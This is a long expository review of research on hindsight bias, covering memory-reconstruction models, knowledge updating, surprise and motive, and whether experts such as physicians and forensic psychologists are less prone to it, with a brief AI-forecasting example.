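Rothfeld, Bayen and Schaper (2026), in *Depressive Symptoms and Cognitions of Foreseeability and Inevitability of Personal Events*, tested the link using events from people's own lives rather than imagined ones. Between April 20 and May 4, 2020, during Germany's first Covid-19 lockdown, they asked 681 people to think of the most negative and the most positive event that had happened to them because of the pandemic. The most common bad events people described were loneliness and isolation, followed by illness and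 death. Participants also thought of one bad and one good event that might still happen, and rated the foreseeability and inevitability of all four on seven-point scales.

Depressive symptoms made no detectable difference to how inevitable or foreseeable people rated past events. The sample was large enough to detect a weak correlation of 0.14 about 95% of the time. People rated bad past events as more inevitable than good ones, by 0.84 points, and as slightly more foreseeable, by 0.25 points. For future events, people with more symptoms rated good events as less foreseeable and less inevitable, and bad events as more inevitable. These links were weak, each explaining about 1% of the differences between people, and they cannot be hindsight bias because the events had not happened yet.

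Rothfeld and colleagues suggest that pandemic events were beyond people's control, unlike the hotel booking, so nobody needed to deny having foreseen them. This explanation fits the data, but it is a guess made after seeing the results. Nobody had rated the past events before they happened, so the study measured how inevitable and foreseeable they seemed afterward, not how much the outcome had changed those impressions. People also chose their own events, and a lost job and a canceled party are hard to compare. The evidence linking depressive symptoms to hindsight bias therefore comes from imagined situations, and whether the link holds for real ones is an open question.

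### Three questions about one AI forecast

Suppose that in January 2025 a researcher wrote down a 20% chance that an AI system would reach a gold-medal score at that summer's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. In July, a Google DeepMind system scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold, and she now feels that she saw it coming.

She can look up the forecast she wrote down. If it was 20% and she guesses 50% before checking, her memory is off by 30 points toward the outcome. The written forecast also rules out "I knew it would happen", because nobody who knows that something will happen gives it a 20% chance.

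*Did it have to happen?* Her note doesn't help answer this. With one point less, the system would have earned silver, and it might have lost that point on slightly harder problems. But OpenAI reported the same score for its own system, which makes luck a less convincing explanation. Perhaps some AI system was bound to reach gold within a few years, and she may be thinking of that, but she had forecast that it would happen in 2025.

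To answer *Could I have known?*, she has to go back to the evidence that was public in January. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's systems had scored 28 points, one short of gold. But people had first translated the problems into a formal language, and the systems had needed up to three days for some problems, while contestants get nine hours for all six. Someone who weighed these facts might reasonably have said 40% or 50%, but hardly 95%. People working on the new systems had better evidence, which she could not have seen. If she decides that 20% was too low, she should look for the mistake in how she weighed the 2024 result, which she would have no reason to do if she felt she had known all along.

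## How memory rebuilds a forgotten forecast

A forecaster who wrote 20% and later says it was 50% may not remember the number at all. People who can't remember a forecast often work out what they must have said, and by then they know the outcome. Psychologists call this *reconstruction*.

Groß and Bayen (2017), in *Effects of dysphoria and induced negative mood on the processes underlying hindsight bias*, give the example of a woman who estimates that Agatha Christie wrote 54 detective stories, learns that the true number is 66, and then recalls having said 58. Learning the answer may have made the 54 harder to retrieve, which researchers call *recollection bias*. Once retrieval had failed, it may also have pulled her reconstruction toward 66, which they call *reconstruction bias*. Nobody can tell from the 58 alone which of these happened, or whether she misremembered for some other reason.

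### Separating retrieval from reconstruction

Erdfelder and Buchner (1998), in *Decomposing the hindsight bias*, separated recollection from reconstruction with a *multinomial processing tree*. In this statistical model, each answer lies at the end of a path through several branches. Researchers estimate the probability of each branch from how often each kind of answer occurs. The model applies to the memory design, in which participants see the correct answers to some questions (experimental items) but not others (control items) before recalling their original answers. For each item, the model uses only the order of the original, recalled and correct answers, such as original < recalled < correct.

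The model has 13 parameters, of which four do most of the work:

- *rC* is the probability of retrieving the original answer to a control item.
- *rE* is the same probability for an experimental item.
- *b* is the probability that the correct answer biases the reconstruction when retrieval fails.
- *c* is the probability that people give the correct answer itself as their own earlier one.

Recollection bias is *rC* − *rE*. Reconstructions of control items can move toward the truth only by chance, so they serve as the baseline. If reconstructions of experimental items move toward the truth more often than this, the excess is evidence of reconstruction bias.

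Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose there are 1,000 items of each kind, with *rC* = 0.30, *rE* = 0.27 and *b* = 0.40. Participants retrieve 300 of their answers to control items and reconstruct 700. For experimental items they retrieve 270 and reconstruct 730, and the correct answer biases 40% of those reconstructions, or 292. If seeing the answers had not harmed retrieval, participants would have reconstructed only 700, of which 280 would have been biased. The harm to retrieval therefore accounts for 12 of the 292 biased answers, or about 4%. In general, its share is

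(*rC* − *rE*) / (1 − *rE*)

so it doesn't depend on *b*. But if *b* were zero, there would be no biased answers to share out. The lost memories would produce more errors, but not errors that lean toward the truth.

The gap of 0.03 between *rC* and *rE* is realistic. *Explaining individual differences in cognitive processes underlying hindsight bias* (Coolin, Erdfelder and colleagues, 2015) cites a review of 11 studies in which the average gap was 0.03, with a range of −0.05 to 0.22 across 34 experimental conditions. Even with the largest gap and the same invented *rC*, harm to retrieval would account for only about 24% of the biased answers. These shares measure how many answers moved, not how far.

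The model can also show that similar amounts of bias have different sources. In Groß and Bayen's experiment with 142 female students, those in a neutral mood, those the researchers had put in a sad mood, and those with depressive symptoms all showed hindsight bias. Students with depressive symptoms had a stronger reconstruction bias than those in a neutral mood, but only the neutral group showed a recollection bias. Only 19 students had depressive symptoms, so this result needs repeating.

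### What pulls the reconstruction

The multinomial model measures how often the correct answer biases a reconstruction, but doesn't explain how. The simplest explanation is *anchoring*, which doesn't require any change in the woman's knowledge of Agatha Christie. She starts from 66, moves down because she knows she was less well informed before, and stops too soon, at 58.

One explanation is that a person who has forgotten her forecast answers the question again using what she now knows. Hoffrage, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Hindsight Bias: A By-Product of Knowledge Updating?*, turned this idea into a model of choices between two options called RAFT, short for Reconstruction After Feedback with Take the Best. The model assumes that people who can't retrieve their original choice make it again, that they do this by trying to recall the knowledge they used the first time, and that the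 outcome has already changed some of that knowledge, especially by filling gaps.

Hertwig, Fanselow and Hoffrage (2003), in *How knowledge and heuristics affect our reconstruction of the past*, illustrate the RAFT model with a bet on the 2000 American presidential election. Their colleague Peter had picked Al Gore, but after George W. Bush won, he recalled having picked Bush. The table shows how RAFT would explain his false memory. A plus means a clue favors the candidate, a minus means it does not, and a question mark means Peter didn't know whether it did. His most trusted clue is at the top.

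| Clue | Gore, before | Bush, before | Gore, after | Bush, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promises economic prosperity | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Has charisma | − | ? | − | **+** |
| Is a president seeking re-election | − | − | − | − |
| Belongs to the party in power | + | − | + | − |

Peter chooses with a rule called "Take the Best." He goes down the list, stops at the first clue that favors one candidate, and ignores the rest. Before the election, he had to go to the last clue, which favored Gore. Afterward, Bush's victory has filled the gap in what Peter knew about Bush's charisma, the second clue. He now stops there and concludes that he must have picked Bush.

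The outcome affects Peter's recalled choice only by changing his clues. If it had filled a gap in a clue ranked below the one that decided his choice, his answer would have stayed the same. A clue that he misremembered for some other reason could even have turned his answer away from the outcome. Simple anchoring gives no reason to expect such reversals. In two studies, Hoffrage and colleagues found that people's recalled knowledge shifted toward the outcome. RAFT accounted for 75% of the cases in which people showed hindsight bias or its reverse. Helping people recall what they had known also reduced the bias.

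But "updating" is a generous word for what happens to Peter. He inferred from the result, perhaps reasonably, that Bush was charismatic, and then treated that inference as something he had known all along.

Pohl and Eisenhauer (1997) proposed a different mechanism in *SARA*, which stands for Selective Activation and Reconstructive Anchoring. In their model, people estimate a number by sampling memories related to it. Suppose the woman in the Christie example remembers a friend's shelf of about forty paperbacks and also remembers that Christie published for more than fifty years. Each memory is more likely to come to mind the more strongly it is linked to whatever she is thinking about. Learning the number 66 can strengthen its links to memories that suggest a high number. It can also bring those memories to mind when she tries to reconstruct her estimate. Either way, she thinks of the long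 career more often than the shelf, and her reconstruction rises.

SARA therefore includes a kind of anchoring in which the number changes which memories people find. The model also covers experiments in which people see a number before estimating. Heydemann and Pohl used it to simulate anchoring in children and adults, and reproduced the difference between the two groups without changing the model's parameters.

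*Cognitive process models of hindsight bias*, by Blank and Nestler, compares RAFT and SARA with a third model, which concerns the causes people find for an event and belongs with the explanations based on storytelling and surprise. RAFT and SARA both trace the bias to changes in what people know or can bring to mind. Under RAFT, people should fill in facts they had left blank, while under SARA they should more easily recall some facts they already had, without needing new ones. Simple anchoring requires neither change, because the number alone is enough to cause the bias.

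### Bias without seeing the answer

One way to test anchoring is to teach people something useful without telling them the answers to the questions they had estimated. Groß, Kreis and colleagues (2023) did this in *Knowledge updating in real-world estimation*, using a method from research on estimation. People who learn that Spain has 48 million inhabitants often make better estimates for other countries, because they get a better sense of how large populations usually are. Researchers call such facts *seed facts*.

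In one experiment, people estimated the populations of countries, saw the true figures, recalled their original estimates and then made new ones. Their recalled estimates shifted toward the truth. Their new estimates also improved, even for countries whose populations they had not seen.

In the second experiment, some people saw only the populations of other countries. They still recalled their original estimates as closer to the truth than they had been. Another group saw the correct numbers for the original countries, but falsely labeled as something else, such as film budgets. These people showed no hindsight bias, and their new estimates did not improve.

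Kreis, Hermann and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight bias through knowledge updating*, repeated the second experiment with a more familiar subject, the sugar content of foods. They analyzed data from 300 people, who each first estimated the sugar in 32 foods, such as a kiwi weighing 85 grams. One group then learned the correct amounts, and another learned the amounts in 32 different foods. A third group saw the correct numbers presented as the longitudes of European cities, so the kiwi's 8 grams might appear as the longitude of Basel. A control group read an unrelated text. Everyone then tried to recall their original estimates and made estimates for new foods.

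The table gives the change in average error, in grams, compared with the original estimates. A minus sign means the answers were closer to the truth.

| What people saw | Recalled estimates | Estimates for new foods |
|---|---|---|
| Correct amounts for the same foods | −2.9 | −6.6 |
| Correct amounts for other foods | −2.3 | −3.7 |
| Correct numbers labeled as longitudes | +0.9 | +0.5 |
| Unrelated text | +1.1 | −0.9 |

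The changes in the last two rows are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. People who saw the correct answers did not show detectably more bias than people who saw only the amounts in other foods. Simple anchoring can't easily explain this, because the second group had no correct answer to anchor on.

These figures leave out answers that people recalled exactly. The groups that saw the longitudes or the unrelated text recalled about 40% of their answers exactly, compared with 35% for those who saw the correct amounts and 33% for those who saw the amounts in other foods. This looks like a small recollection bias, even in people who had not seen the answers. It fits an earlier finding, described by Coolin and colleagues, that learning the length of the Nile can make it harder for people to recall their estimates for other rivers.

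Kreis and colleagues also report that hindsight bias and improvement were both larger for kinds of food that people had originally estimated badly. They see this as further evidence that the two have the same source, but it may partly be because large errors have more room to shrink. Among people who saw the correct amounts, the average error for drinks was originally 20.3 grams, and the recalled estimates were 5.1 grams closer to the truth. For oils and fats, the original error was 7.1 grams and the recalled estimates were 1.9 grams closer. Both errors shrank by about a quarter.

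The experiments also do not rule out anchoring in general. Participants saw all 32 numbers before recalling anything, so a longitude seen minutes earlier was unlikely to influence a particular answer. In Groß and Bayen's experiment, by contrast, the correct answer was on the screen while people tried to recall their own. Kreis and colleagues accept that anchoring might matter more if people saw a number just before each recall. In her dissertation, *On the Factors Shaping Numerical Real-World Estimation* (2025), Kreis also notes that anchors generally have more influence when they seem relevant, and a city's longitude has little relevance to a kiwi.

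### Whether people can return to their earlier view

Fischhoff thought that people absorb an outcome into what they know about an event as soon as they hear it. If this changes their memory for good, they should be unable to judge the event as they would have before. A 2022 online experiment with 90 students at Heidelberg suggests that the change may be reversible.

The students read scenarios that Slovic and Fischhoff used in 1977, such as one about researchers who treat a hurricane with a chemical. They estimated how likely each of two outcomes was, such as the storm growing stronger or weaker. For one scenario, they answered first without knowing the outcome, then again after the researchers told them what it was and asked them to ignore it. Their average estimate for the actual outcome rose from 49.8% to 62.8%, as is usual in hindsight studies.

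For another scenario, the students were first told the outcome and instructed to ignore it, and their estimates averaged 58.9%. They then saw the same scenario without the outcome. Although they had just read how it ended, their average fell to 49.2%, close to that of students who were never told the outcome.

The researchers attribute this to how people interpret requests. If an experimenter tells students an outcome and then asks them to ignore it, they may think the outcome is important. When the experimenter removes it from the page, they understand that they should answer without it. Neither RAFT nor SARA accounts for this effect, since removing a sentence from the page does not remove what the students learned from it.

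The result has two weaknesses. The researchers had explained hindsight bias to the students beforehand, so the students may have known which way their answers should move. And with only two possible outcomes, a student who could not recover an uninformed view could answer 50%, which is almost exactly the average that students gave without knowing the outcome. Scenarios in which uninformed people favor one outcome, perhaps at 20% or 80%, would better test whether people can return to their earlier view.

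Two weeks later, 64 of the students judged the scenarios again without seeing the outcomes. They gave the actual outcome an average probability of 63.2% if they had seen it when they last answered, and 54.2% if they had not. Their latest answer thus seems to have shaped what they remembered, although the second group's average had risen by 5 points in the meantime. Students who said they remembered their earlier answers exactly gave the actual outcome about 68%, compared with about 54% for those who only recognized the scenario, so feeling sure of a memory did not mean a student had escaped the bias.

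### Is the bias a by-product of learning?

Blank, Musch and Pohl wrote in 2007 that there was surprisingly little direct research on how hindsight bias relates to learning. The experiments with populations and sugar help fill that gap with good evidence that learning useful facts can produce the bias, at least when people estimate quantities.

Learning probably doesn't fully explain how people recall their estimates. If people only answered the old questions again with their new knowledge, their recalled estimates should have moved about as far toward the truth as their new estimates did. Among people who saw the correct amounts of sugar, the recalled estimates moved less than half as far. Kreis and colleagues suggest that participants also use traces of their original answers or take into account that they were less accurate before.

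There is also evidence that the correct answer intrudes even when ignoring it would help people. Coolin and colleagues found that older adults who were better at suppressing irrelevant information had less reconstruction bias. The pattern was similar in younger adults but not statistically significant. It is hard to see why this ability would matter if the bias came only from improved knowledge.

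Even where the bias comes from learning, the learning would be just as useful without the false memory. Someone who finds out that a plum contains 7 grams of sugar is right to revise her estimate for a kiwi. She would estimate the next fruit just as well if she said "I don't remember what I guessed" instead of claiming to have guessed lower. Kreis argues that hindsight bias need not interfere with learning new facts. It may still do harm when people, such as forecasters, need to notice how uncertain or mistaken they were.

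The argument from learning is also stronger for foods than for single events, because people can learn much more about what a typical food contains from thirty-two foods than about other airlines from one bankruptcy. Kreis cites a 2019 study in which people showed hindsight bias about events after new information led them to revise their assumptions, so updating probably plays some part with single events too. But it would justify only a small part of the airline forecaster's change from 20% to 50%.

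## Explanation, surprise and self-interest as causes

The memory models explain how someone who has forgotten a forecast of 20% can remember it as 50%, but not why the airline's failure can seem inevitable to someone who never made a forecast, or why its managers might insist that nobody could have foreseen it. Those beliefs depend on the causes people find for an event and on what they would like to be true about themselves.

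### Finding a story for the outcome

People who learn an outcome usually look for causes that lead to it, a process psychologists call *sense-making*. A reader who hears of the bankruptcy might recall the airline's debts and a rise in fuel prices, and combine them into a story that could hardly end any other way. Roese and Vohs link sense-making mainly to the feeling that the outcome was inevitable, and argue that a better story leads to greater hindsight bias.

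Knowing the outcome is not always enough to produce the bias. In an experiment by Yopchick and Kim, which Bernstein and colleagues describe, people read about a fictional battle between the Hutu and the Tutsi and estimated how likely each side's victory would have seemed to someone who did not know the result. People who learned that the Hutu had won and that Hutu troops were better disciplined showed hindsight bias. Those who learned that the Hutu had won and an irrelevant fact, such as that the Hutu had begun the battle by marching west, showed none. When the Tutsi won in spite of the Hutu's discipline, people thought an uninformed reader would have expected the Hutu to win. They probably assumed that this reader also knew about the discipline, although only people who were told the result had read about it.

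Sense-making also seems to take effort. In another experiment, people showed hindsight bias while keeping a two-digit number in mind, but not while keeping an eight-digit one in mind. This counts against Fischhoff's idea that people absorb an outcome automatically. However, participants had to remember the number both when they learned the outcome and when they recalled their earlier answer, so the longer number could have interfered at either point.

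The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1993 that people reason differently about causes in hindsight. Beforehand, they can see that one situation may lead to many outcomes, but afterward they start from the outcome that happened and trace a path to it.

Studying only the failures can mislead a reviewer, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 100 airlines have heavy debts and 100 do not, and that within a year 20 of the indebted airlines and 5 of the others fail. Heavy debts appear in 80% of the 25 failures, which makes debt look like a convincing cause. But 80 of the 100 indebted airlines survived, so a forecaster who knew only about the debts was right to give a 20% chance of failure. To see this, a reviewer has to consider the indebted airlines that survived, and a bankruptcy does not bring those to mind.

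Imagining how things might have gone differently can reduce or increase hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs point out that thinking "she could have won" makes a player's defeat seem less inevitable. But thinking "if she had trained harder, she would have won" can make it seem more inevitable, because it supplies a cause.

### When the outcome is a surprise

Experiments have found that surprising outcomes sometimes increase hindsight bias, sometimes remove it and sometimes reverse it. In a reversal, people underestimate how likely they had thought the outcome was. The increases may seem odd, because being surprised by a result is good evidence of not having expected it.

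Pezzo (2003), in *Surprise, defence, or making sense*, distinguishes two kinds of surprise. *Initial surprise* occurs when an outcome does not fit people's expectations, and it prompts them to look for an explanation. *Resultant surprise* is what remains after they have looked. Suppose an airline that had seemed healthy fails, and someone startled by the news learns that its main lender had withdrawn credit in August. The failure now makes sense to her, so she is no longer very surprised and feels she could have predicted it. If she finds no explanation, she stays surprised and concludes that nobody could have known. An expected outcome produces little bias because it gives people little to explain.

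Calvillo and Gomes found this pattern with animations of traffic, some of which ended in a crash. One group stopped each animation as soon as they were certain a crash would happen. Others first saw how it ended and then judged when someone who had not seen the ending would stop it. Separate raters had scored how surprising each crash was. People who knew the ending showed no bias for unsurprising crashes. They thought others would see moderately surprising crashes coming sooner than the first group did, and very surprising crashes later than the first group did.

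Müller and Stahlberg (2007), in *The Role of Surprise in Hindsight Bias*, agree that surprise can start a search for an explanation, but they propose two other effects. People may take their surprise as direct evidence that their prediction was far from the result. Surprise can also bias the search by bringing to mind information that fits the feeling of surprise. A colleague who is shocked by the bankruptcy may mostly remember the airline's full planes and new routes, and so find no explanation. The search for an explanation makes hindsight bias stronger, while the other two effects can weaken or reverse it.

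On both accounts, hindsight bias depends heavily on whether people find a satisfactory explanation for the outcome. In Müller and Stahlberg's model, it also depends on how far people rely on the feeling of surprise instead of looking for an explanation.

Ash (2006), in *Can Exposure to Post-outcome Information "Debias" the Hindsight Bias?*, tested rival predictions about surprise. In the study, 133 students read about a tennis match or an ancient battle, with equally good evidence for both sides, and rated how likely each side was to win. They then learned who had won. Some also read arguments for the winner, some for the loser, and some read nothing more. A week later they tried to recall their ratings.

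If surprise leads people to think "I would never have known that", arguments for the loser should reduce or reverse the bias. If people absorb whatever supports an outcome, those arguments should also reduce the bias, because they support the other outcome. Only Pezzo's account predicts an increase, because the arguments make the outcome more surprising and so prompt more sense-making. Students who read arguments for the loser found the outcome more surprising than those who read arguments for the winner, and they showed a bias of *d* = 0.48, compared with 0.25 in each of the other groups. But the difference was not statistically significant, and Ash calculated that the study had only a 17% chance of detecting such a difference. The finding therefore gives Pezzo's account only weak support.

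Pezzo's account is also easy to apply after the fact. A researcher who finds a strong bias can always conclude that people made sense of the outcome, and one who finds none can conclude that they failed. Ash similarly argues that without a theory of what surprises people, researchers can't use the account to make clear predictions. The traffic experiment partly avoids the problem because other people had rated the surprise, but nobody measured whether participants found an explanation for each crash.

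### Ease mistaken for likelihood

Something that is easy to understand can seem to have been easy to predict. *Fluency* is psychologists' term for how easily people take in information or reach a conclusion, and Roese and Vohs connect it mainly to foreseeability.

In one set of experiments, people had to give either two or ten explanations for an outcome. Those who had to give ten showed less hindsight bias than those who had to give two, apparently because it was hard to think of so many. When people instead had to explain how things could have turned out differently, those who had to think of ten ways showed more bias, apparently because the difficulty made other outcomes seem implausible. These effects disappeared when the experimenters led people to blame the difficulty on something irrelevant, such as the lighting in the room.

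Bernstein and colleagues cite a simpler demonstration in which hindsight bias was more frequent when questions appeared in colors that were easy to read. A question's color is no evidence about its answer, so this effect can't come from learning anything. It also suggests that people who review accidents and failures may find a disaster more foreseeable after reading a clear report than after reading a muddled one with the same facts, though these experiments did not test that.

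### Order, credit and comfort

The causes so far can operate even when nobody wants a particular answer, but people often care how a past event looks. Roese and Vohs argue that people find the idea that much of life depends on chance threatening, and that hindsight bias makes the world seem more orderly. People with a stronger need for control, or for definite answers, do show more bias. This does not prove that they are comforting themselves, since someone who wants a definite answer may also settle more quickly on a single story.

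People also want to look competent. A voter or sports fan who had no influence on a result can gain credit by claiming to have known it in advance. A manager whose decision led to a loss has the opposite incentive, because foreseeing the loss would make her responsible for it. Psychologists use the term *defensive processing* for judging a bad outcome less foreseeable to protect oneself. Pezzo found signs in his 2003 experiments that it may occur only when people feel responsible for the outcome.

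Another way to cope with a bad outcome is to decide that it was unavoidable. Tykocinski (2001), in *I never had a chance*, calls this *retroactive pessimism*. In one of her studies, people who imagined missing a limited-time discount on a watch they wanted judged that they'd had little chance of arriving in time. In the other, Israelis rated the candidates' chances before and after the 1999 election for prime minister, which Benjamin Netanyahu lost. Netanyahu's supporters showed more hindsight bias than his opponents did.

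Defensive processing and retroactive pessimism can occur together, as when supporters of Leipzig's Olympic bid called its failure both inevitable and unforeseeable.

### Testing motive against memory

To show that motive matters, researchers have to compare people who have the same information but different stakes. Mark, Boburka and colleagues (2003), in *I couldn't have seen it coming*, did this with a stock-market game. Two participants received imaginary shares, and a third only watched. One shareholder had a large gain or a large loss, and the other had a modest gain. Participants with a large loss rated the result as less foreseeable than observers or participants with a large gain did. The observers had watched the same game, so a lack of information does not easily explain the difference.

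Tykocinski and Steinberg ran a similar test of retroactive pessimism by asking people to imagine missing a plane by 10 or 50 minutes, at a cost of $30 or $435. People then thought of things that might have let them catch the plane, such as checking in a suitcase the evening before, and judged how likely these were to have worked. When the loss was large, people who had missed by 10 minutes showed more hindsight bias than those who had missed by 50, even though it should be easier to imagine catching a flight missed by 10 minutes. A wish to avoid painful thoughts could explain this result, which sense-making alone does not obviously explain. However, the flights were imaginary.

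Real disappointments are harder to interpret. Before a basketball game between two rival American universities, Wann, Grieve and colleagues (2008), in *Use of Retroactive Pessimism as a Method of Coping with Identity Threat*, asked 136 students at the two schools to rate each team's chances on a scale from 1 to 9. A few days after Murray State won 83–72, the students rated what the chances had been.

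| Students' own team | Winner's chances, before | Winner's chances, after | Loser's chances, before | Loser's chances, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Won | 5.57 | 5.96 | 5.17 | 4.57 |
| Lost | 4.31 | 5.63 | 6.21 | 5.02 |

The losing side's students changed their ratings much more, as retroactive pessimism predicts, and those who identified most strongly with their team raised the rival's chances the most. But the losing side had been overconfident before the game, so they had more to correct, and afterward the two groups nearly agreed. The losing students still rated their own team's chances at 5.02 out of 9, which is far from believing it never had a chance. The question asked for their current opinion of the teams' chances rather than their earlier one, so some of the change may be ordinary learning. Disappointment did not explain why strong identification went with a larger change.

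Participants in a public cholesterol screening in Berlin predicted their result about 30 to 40 minutes before they learned it, using a seven-point scale where 4 meant optimal and 7 meant very high. They recalled their prediction shortly after hearing the result and again about five weeks later. Of the 903 people who completed every step, 323 had been wrong about whether their level was elevated. The result was worse than expected for 198 and better for 125.

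Shortly after the result, 26% of the 323 recalled a prediction closer to it than their actual one, and 4% recalled one further away. Five weeks later, the figures were 21% and 32%. The reversal came from the people with bad news, who now remembered their predictions as 0.3 to 0.5 points lower, and so more optimistic, than they had been. People with good news showed no reliable shift at either time.

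The usual memory models don't predict that people will move away from an outcome they know, or that bad news will affect them differently from good. The researchers suggest that people first wanted to feel that the result made sense and that they could do something about it, and later wanted to avoid blame. Surprise doesn't easily explain the reversal. Someone who remembers the shock but not the number could infer that she had expected something very different, but the people with good news had reported more surprise, and their memories did not reverse. Some doubt remains because nobody waited five weeks without hearing a result. The people with good news also recalled slightly lower numbers than they had given, so part of the reversal may be a general drift downward.

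Pezzo and Beckstead (2008), in *The Effects of Disappointment on Hindsight Bias for Real-World Outcomes*, asked 153 students to estimate how likely each of 30 events was to happen to them in the next two months, and later to recall their estimates. Among events that happened, the bias was smaller for bad ones, as defensive processing predicts. It was larger for events that the students thought they could control. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people avoid blame, though students may have been claiming credit for good events they had brought about.

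### How much motive adds

People show hindsight bias even when they have no motive for it. Fischhoff's students had no stake in the Gurka war, and the bias also appears on trivia questions such as how much sugar a kiwi contains. Guilbault and colleagues found a larger average effect for neutral outcomes than for good or bad ones, which would be odd if wishes were a main cause. Opposing wishes could partly cancel out in an average, but they would still be acting on top of a bias that exists without them. Blank, Musch and Pohl likewise describe motivational explanations as supplements to the cognitive ones.

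Self-interest may affect hindsight bias through the way people make sense of an outcome. Pezzo and Pezzo (2007), in *Making sense of failure*, propose that people who suffer an unexpected setback look for its causes as they would with any surprise, but prefer causes outside themselves. If they easily find one, the setback seems to have been inevitable. If they don't, they attribute the setback to chance and show little bias. If their own fault is too obvious to ignore, they may accept it and see the outcome as likely all along, though they may not admit this to others.

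This model fits both retroactive pessimism and defensive processing, but it allows almost any result unless researchers know beforehand which causes people can find. One finding from an experiment with 91 younger and older adults fits its central idea. Participants imagined everyday situations with good or bad endings, most of them taken from the study of depressive symptoms, and received no explanation for the endings. Bad endings seemed less inevitable afterward than before, and the drop was larger than for good endings. The bad endings should have seemed more inevitable if people call bad outcomes inevitable to soften disappointment. Imagined setbacks may not have been painful enough to need softening, but the researchers thought that participants had trouble explaining the endings, which would make it hard to take comfort in thinking they were inevitable.

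The evidence suggests that motives mainly affect what people claim about an outcome, and how strongly, once they can explain it. Motives seem to have a modest effect on how people remember their forecasts and probably a larger one on how foreseeable they judge the outcome to be, which matters in disputes over blame. The airline's managers and its critics may both trace the failure to the same debts, but the managers have a reason to deny that anyone could have foreseen it, and the critics have a reason to claim that they foresaw it. A reviewer with no stake in the airline would not have those incentives but would still reason backward from the bankruptcy.

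## Whether experts are less prone to it

The people who review a failed airline or a missed tumor are usually experts. Expertise could affect each component of hindsight bias differently. An aviation analyst may remember her own forecast more accurately than an outsider remembers his, and she may better judge how the airline's prospects looked before it failed. But she may also be surer that she saw the failure coming. Most studies have measured only one of these components, which helps explain why their results conflict.

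### Physicians who know the diagnosis

Arkes, Wortmann and colleagues (1981), in *Hindsight Bias Among Physicians Weighing the Likelihood of Diagnoses*, gave 75 practicing physicians the same case history and four possible diagnoses. One group of 15 estimated how likely each diagnosis was. The other four groups were each told that a different diagnosis was correct, and estimated the likelihoods they would have given without knowing this.

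Physicians who were not told the correct diagnosis gave a 44% chance to Reiter's syndrome, a form of arthritis that follows an infection, and 29% to gout. Those who were told that one of these was correct showed no bias. But those who were told that the correct diagnosis was one of the two unlikely ones, hepatitis or an arthritis that follows a streptococcal infection, gave it two to three times the probability that the uninformed group did.

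Fischhoff's students showed a similar pattern, with the largest rises in estimated probability for endings that had seemed unlikely. With 15 physicians in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest rise for the likelier diagnoses. It also had no laypeople for comparison, so it shows that medical training does not remove the bias but cannot show whether training reduces it.

Dawson, Arkes and colleagues (1988) compared levels of experience in *Hindsight Bias: An Impediment to Accurate Probability Estimation in Clinicopathologic Conferences*. They questioned 160 physicians and trainees at four of these conferences, which are teaching sessions where physicians discuss a puzzling case before learning the diagnosis. Half estimated the probability of five possible diagnoses before hearing the answer. The other half heard the answer and then gave the estimates they thought they would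 have made without it. In the first group, 30% gave the correct diagnosis the highest probability, compared with 50% in the second.

The less experienced physicians showed the bias on all the cases, but the more experienced ones showed it only on the easier cases. Perhaps experienced physicians know how often colleagues miss the disease in a hard case, so the answer still surprises them. With an easier case, they may feel sure they would have thought of the answer. But there were only four cases, and they must have differed in more than difficulty.

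The bias could make such conferences less useful, because a physician who wrongly believes that she would have reached the diagnosis has less reason to study how she might have missed it. Arkes's later review, *The Consequences of the Hindsight Bias in Medical Decision Making* (2013), connects the bias with physicians' overconfidence and judgments of malpractice.

*Hindsight bias in Emergency Medicine*, a post on the blog St Emlyn's, summarizes a study by Banham-Hall and Stevens in which clinicians reviewed case notes that were identical except for the patient's outcome. They scored the care of a patient with a headache as poor if the patient died and adequate if the patient recovered. The outcome made no such difference in a chest pain case. Senior clinicians were as prone to the effect of outcome as junior ones. Because the clinicians rated the quality of care, not the probability of death,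 the result is closer to outcome bias than to hindsight bias.

### Comparing experts with novices

Two meta-analyses differ on whether experts show less hindsight bias. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found less bias in studies whose participants were familiar with the task. Hertwig and colleagues call this the "expertise effect" and give its size as *r* = 0.42, which is fairly large. Guilbault and colleagues, using a stricter definition of expertise, found no relation between expertise and the bias.

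The 1991 result comes from comparing different studies, not experts and novices doing the same task. Many unfamiliar tasks are almanac questions, which produce more bias than case histories do, so the type of task may explain some of the apparent benefit of expertise. The 2004 definition counted physicians as experts on any diagnostic task, although some physicians rarely diagnose anyone.

*Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts* (Weber, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) compared 52 first-year psychology students with 49 psychologists and psychiatrists who regularly worked with offenders. Everyone read half a page about a young man who had murdered his mother and seemed fairly unlikely to be violent again. They then rated his risk of reoffending, as of his release from prison, on a scale from 0 to 100.

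One group saw only the case. A second group also read that he had committed a violent offense after his release. A third group read this too but was told to disregard it because nobody could have known it at the time. The table shows the average ratings.

| What people read | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The case only | 57 | 45 |
| The case and the later offense | 78 | 50 |
| The same, with an instruction to disregard the offense | 64 | 45 |

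Weber and colleagues conclude that the novices showed hindsight bias and the experts did not. But they analyzed the two groups separately, which makes the evidence for a difference look stronger than it is. After adjustment for gender, the later offense raised the novices' ratings by about 22 points and the experts' by 5, but the experts' figure has a margin of error of roughly 15 points. If the offense affected both groups equally, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in thirteen.

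It is also unclear how much of the rise in the novices' ratings was bias. Nobody told the second group to ignore the offense, and a violent crime is evidence that a man was dangerous when he left prison. In the third group, which used the usual hypothetical design, the novices' ratings were only about 6 points above those of novices who had not read of the offense, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The experts may have differed mainly in knowing, without being told, that a risk assessment should use only what the assessor could have known. About 85% of them said they were aware of cognitive biases in forensic work, compared with 37% of the novices.

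According to Weber and colleagues, an earlier study by LeBourgeois and colleagues (2007) similarly found that psychiatrists with specialized training in forensic risk assessment were less prone to hindsight bias than psychiatrists without it. This comparison is a better test of task-specific training than one between experts and first-year students, who also differ in age and education.

Other evidence suggests that knowledge can make the bias worse. Knoll and Arkes (2016), in *The Effects of Expertise on the Hindsight Bias*, had people read an essay about either baseball or dogs and then answer questions about the baseball essay. Some of those who had read about baseball had to answer as if they had not. People who scored higher on a quiz about baseball's rules and terms were worse at this. In another of their experiments, people who rated their own knowledge highly also showed more bias.

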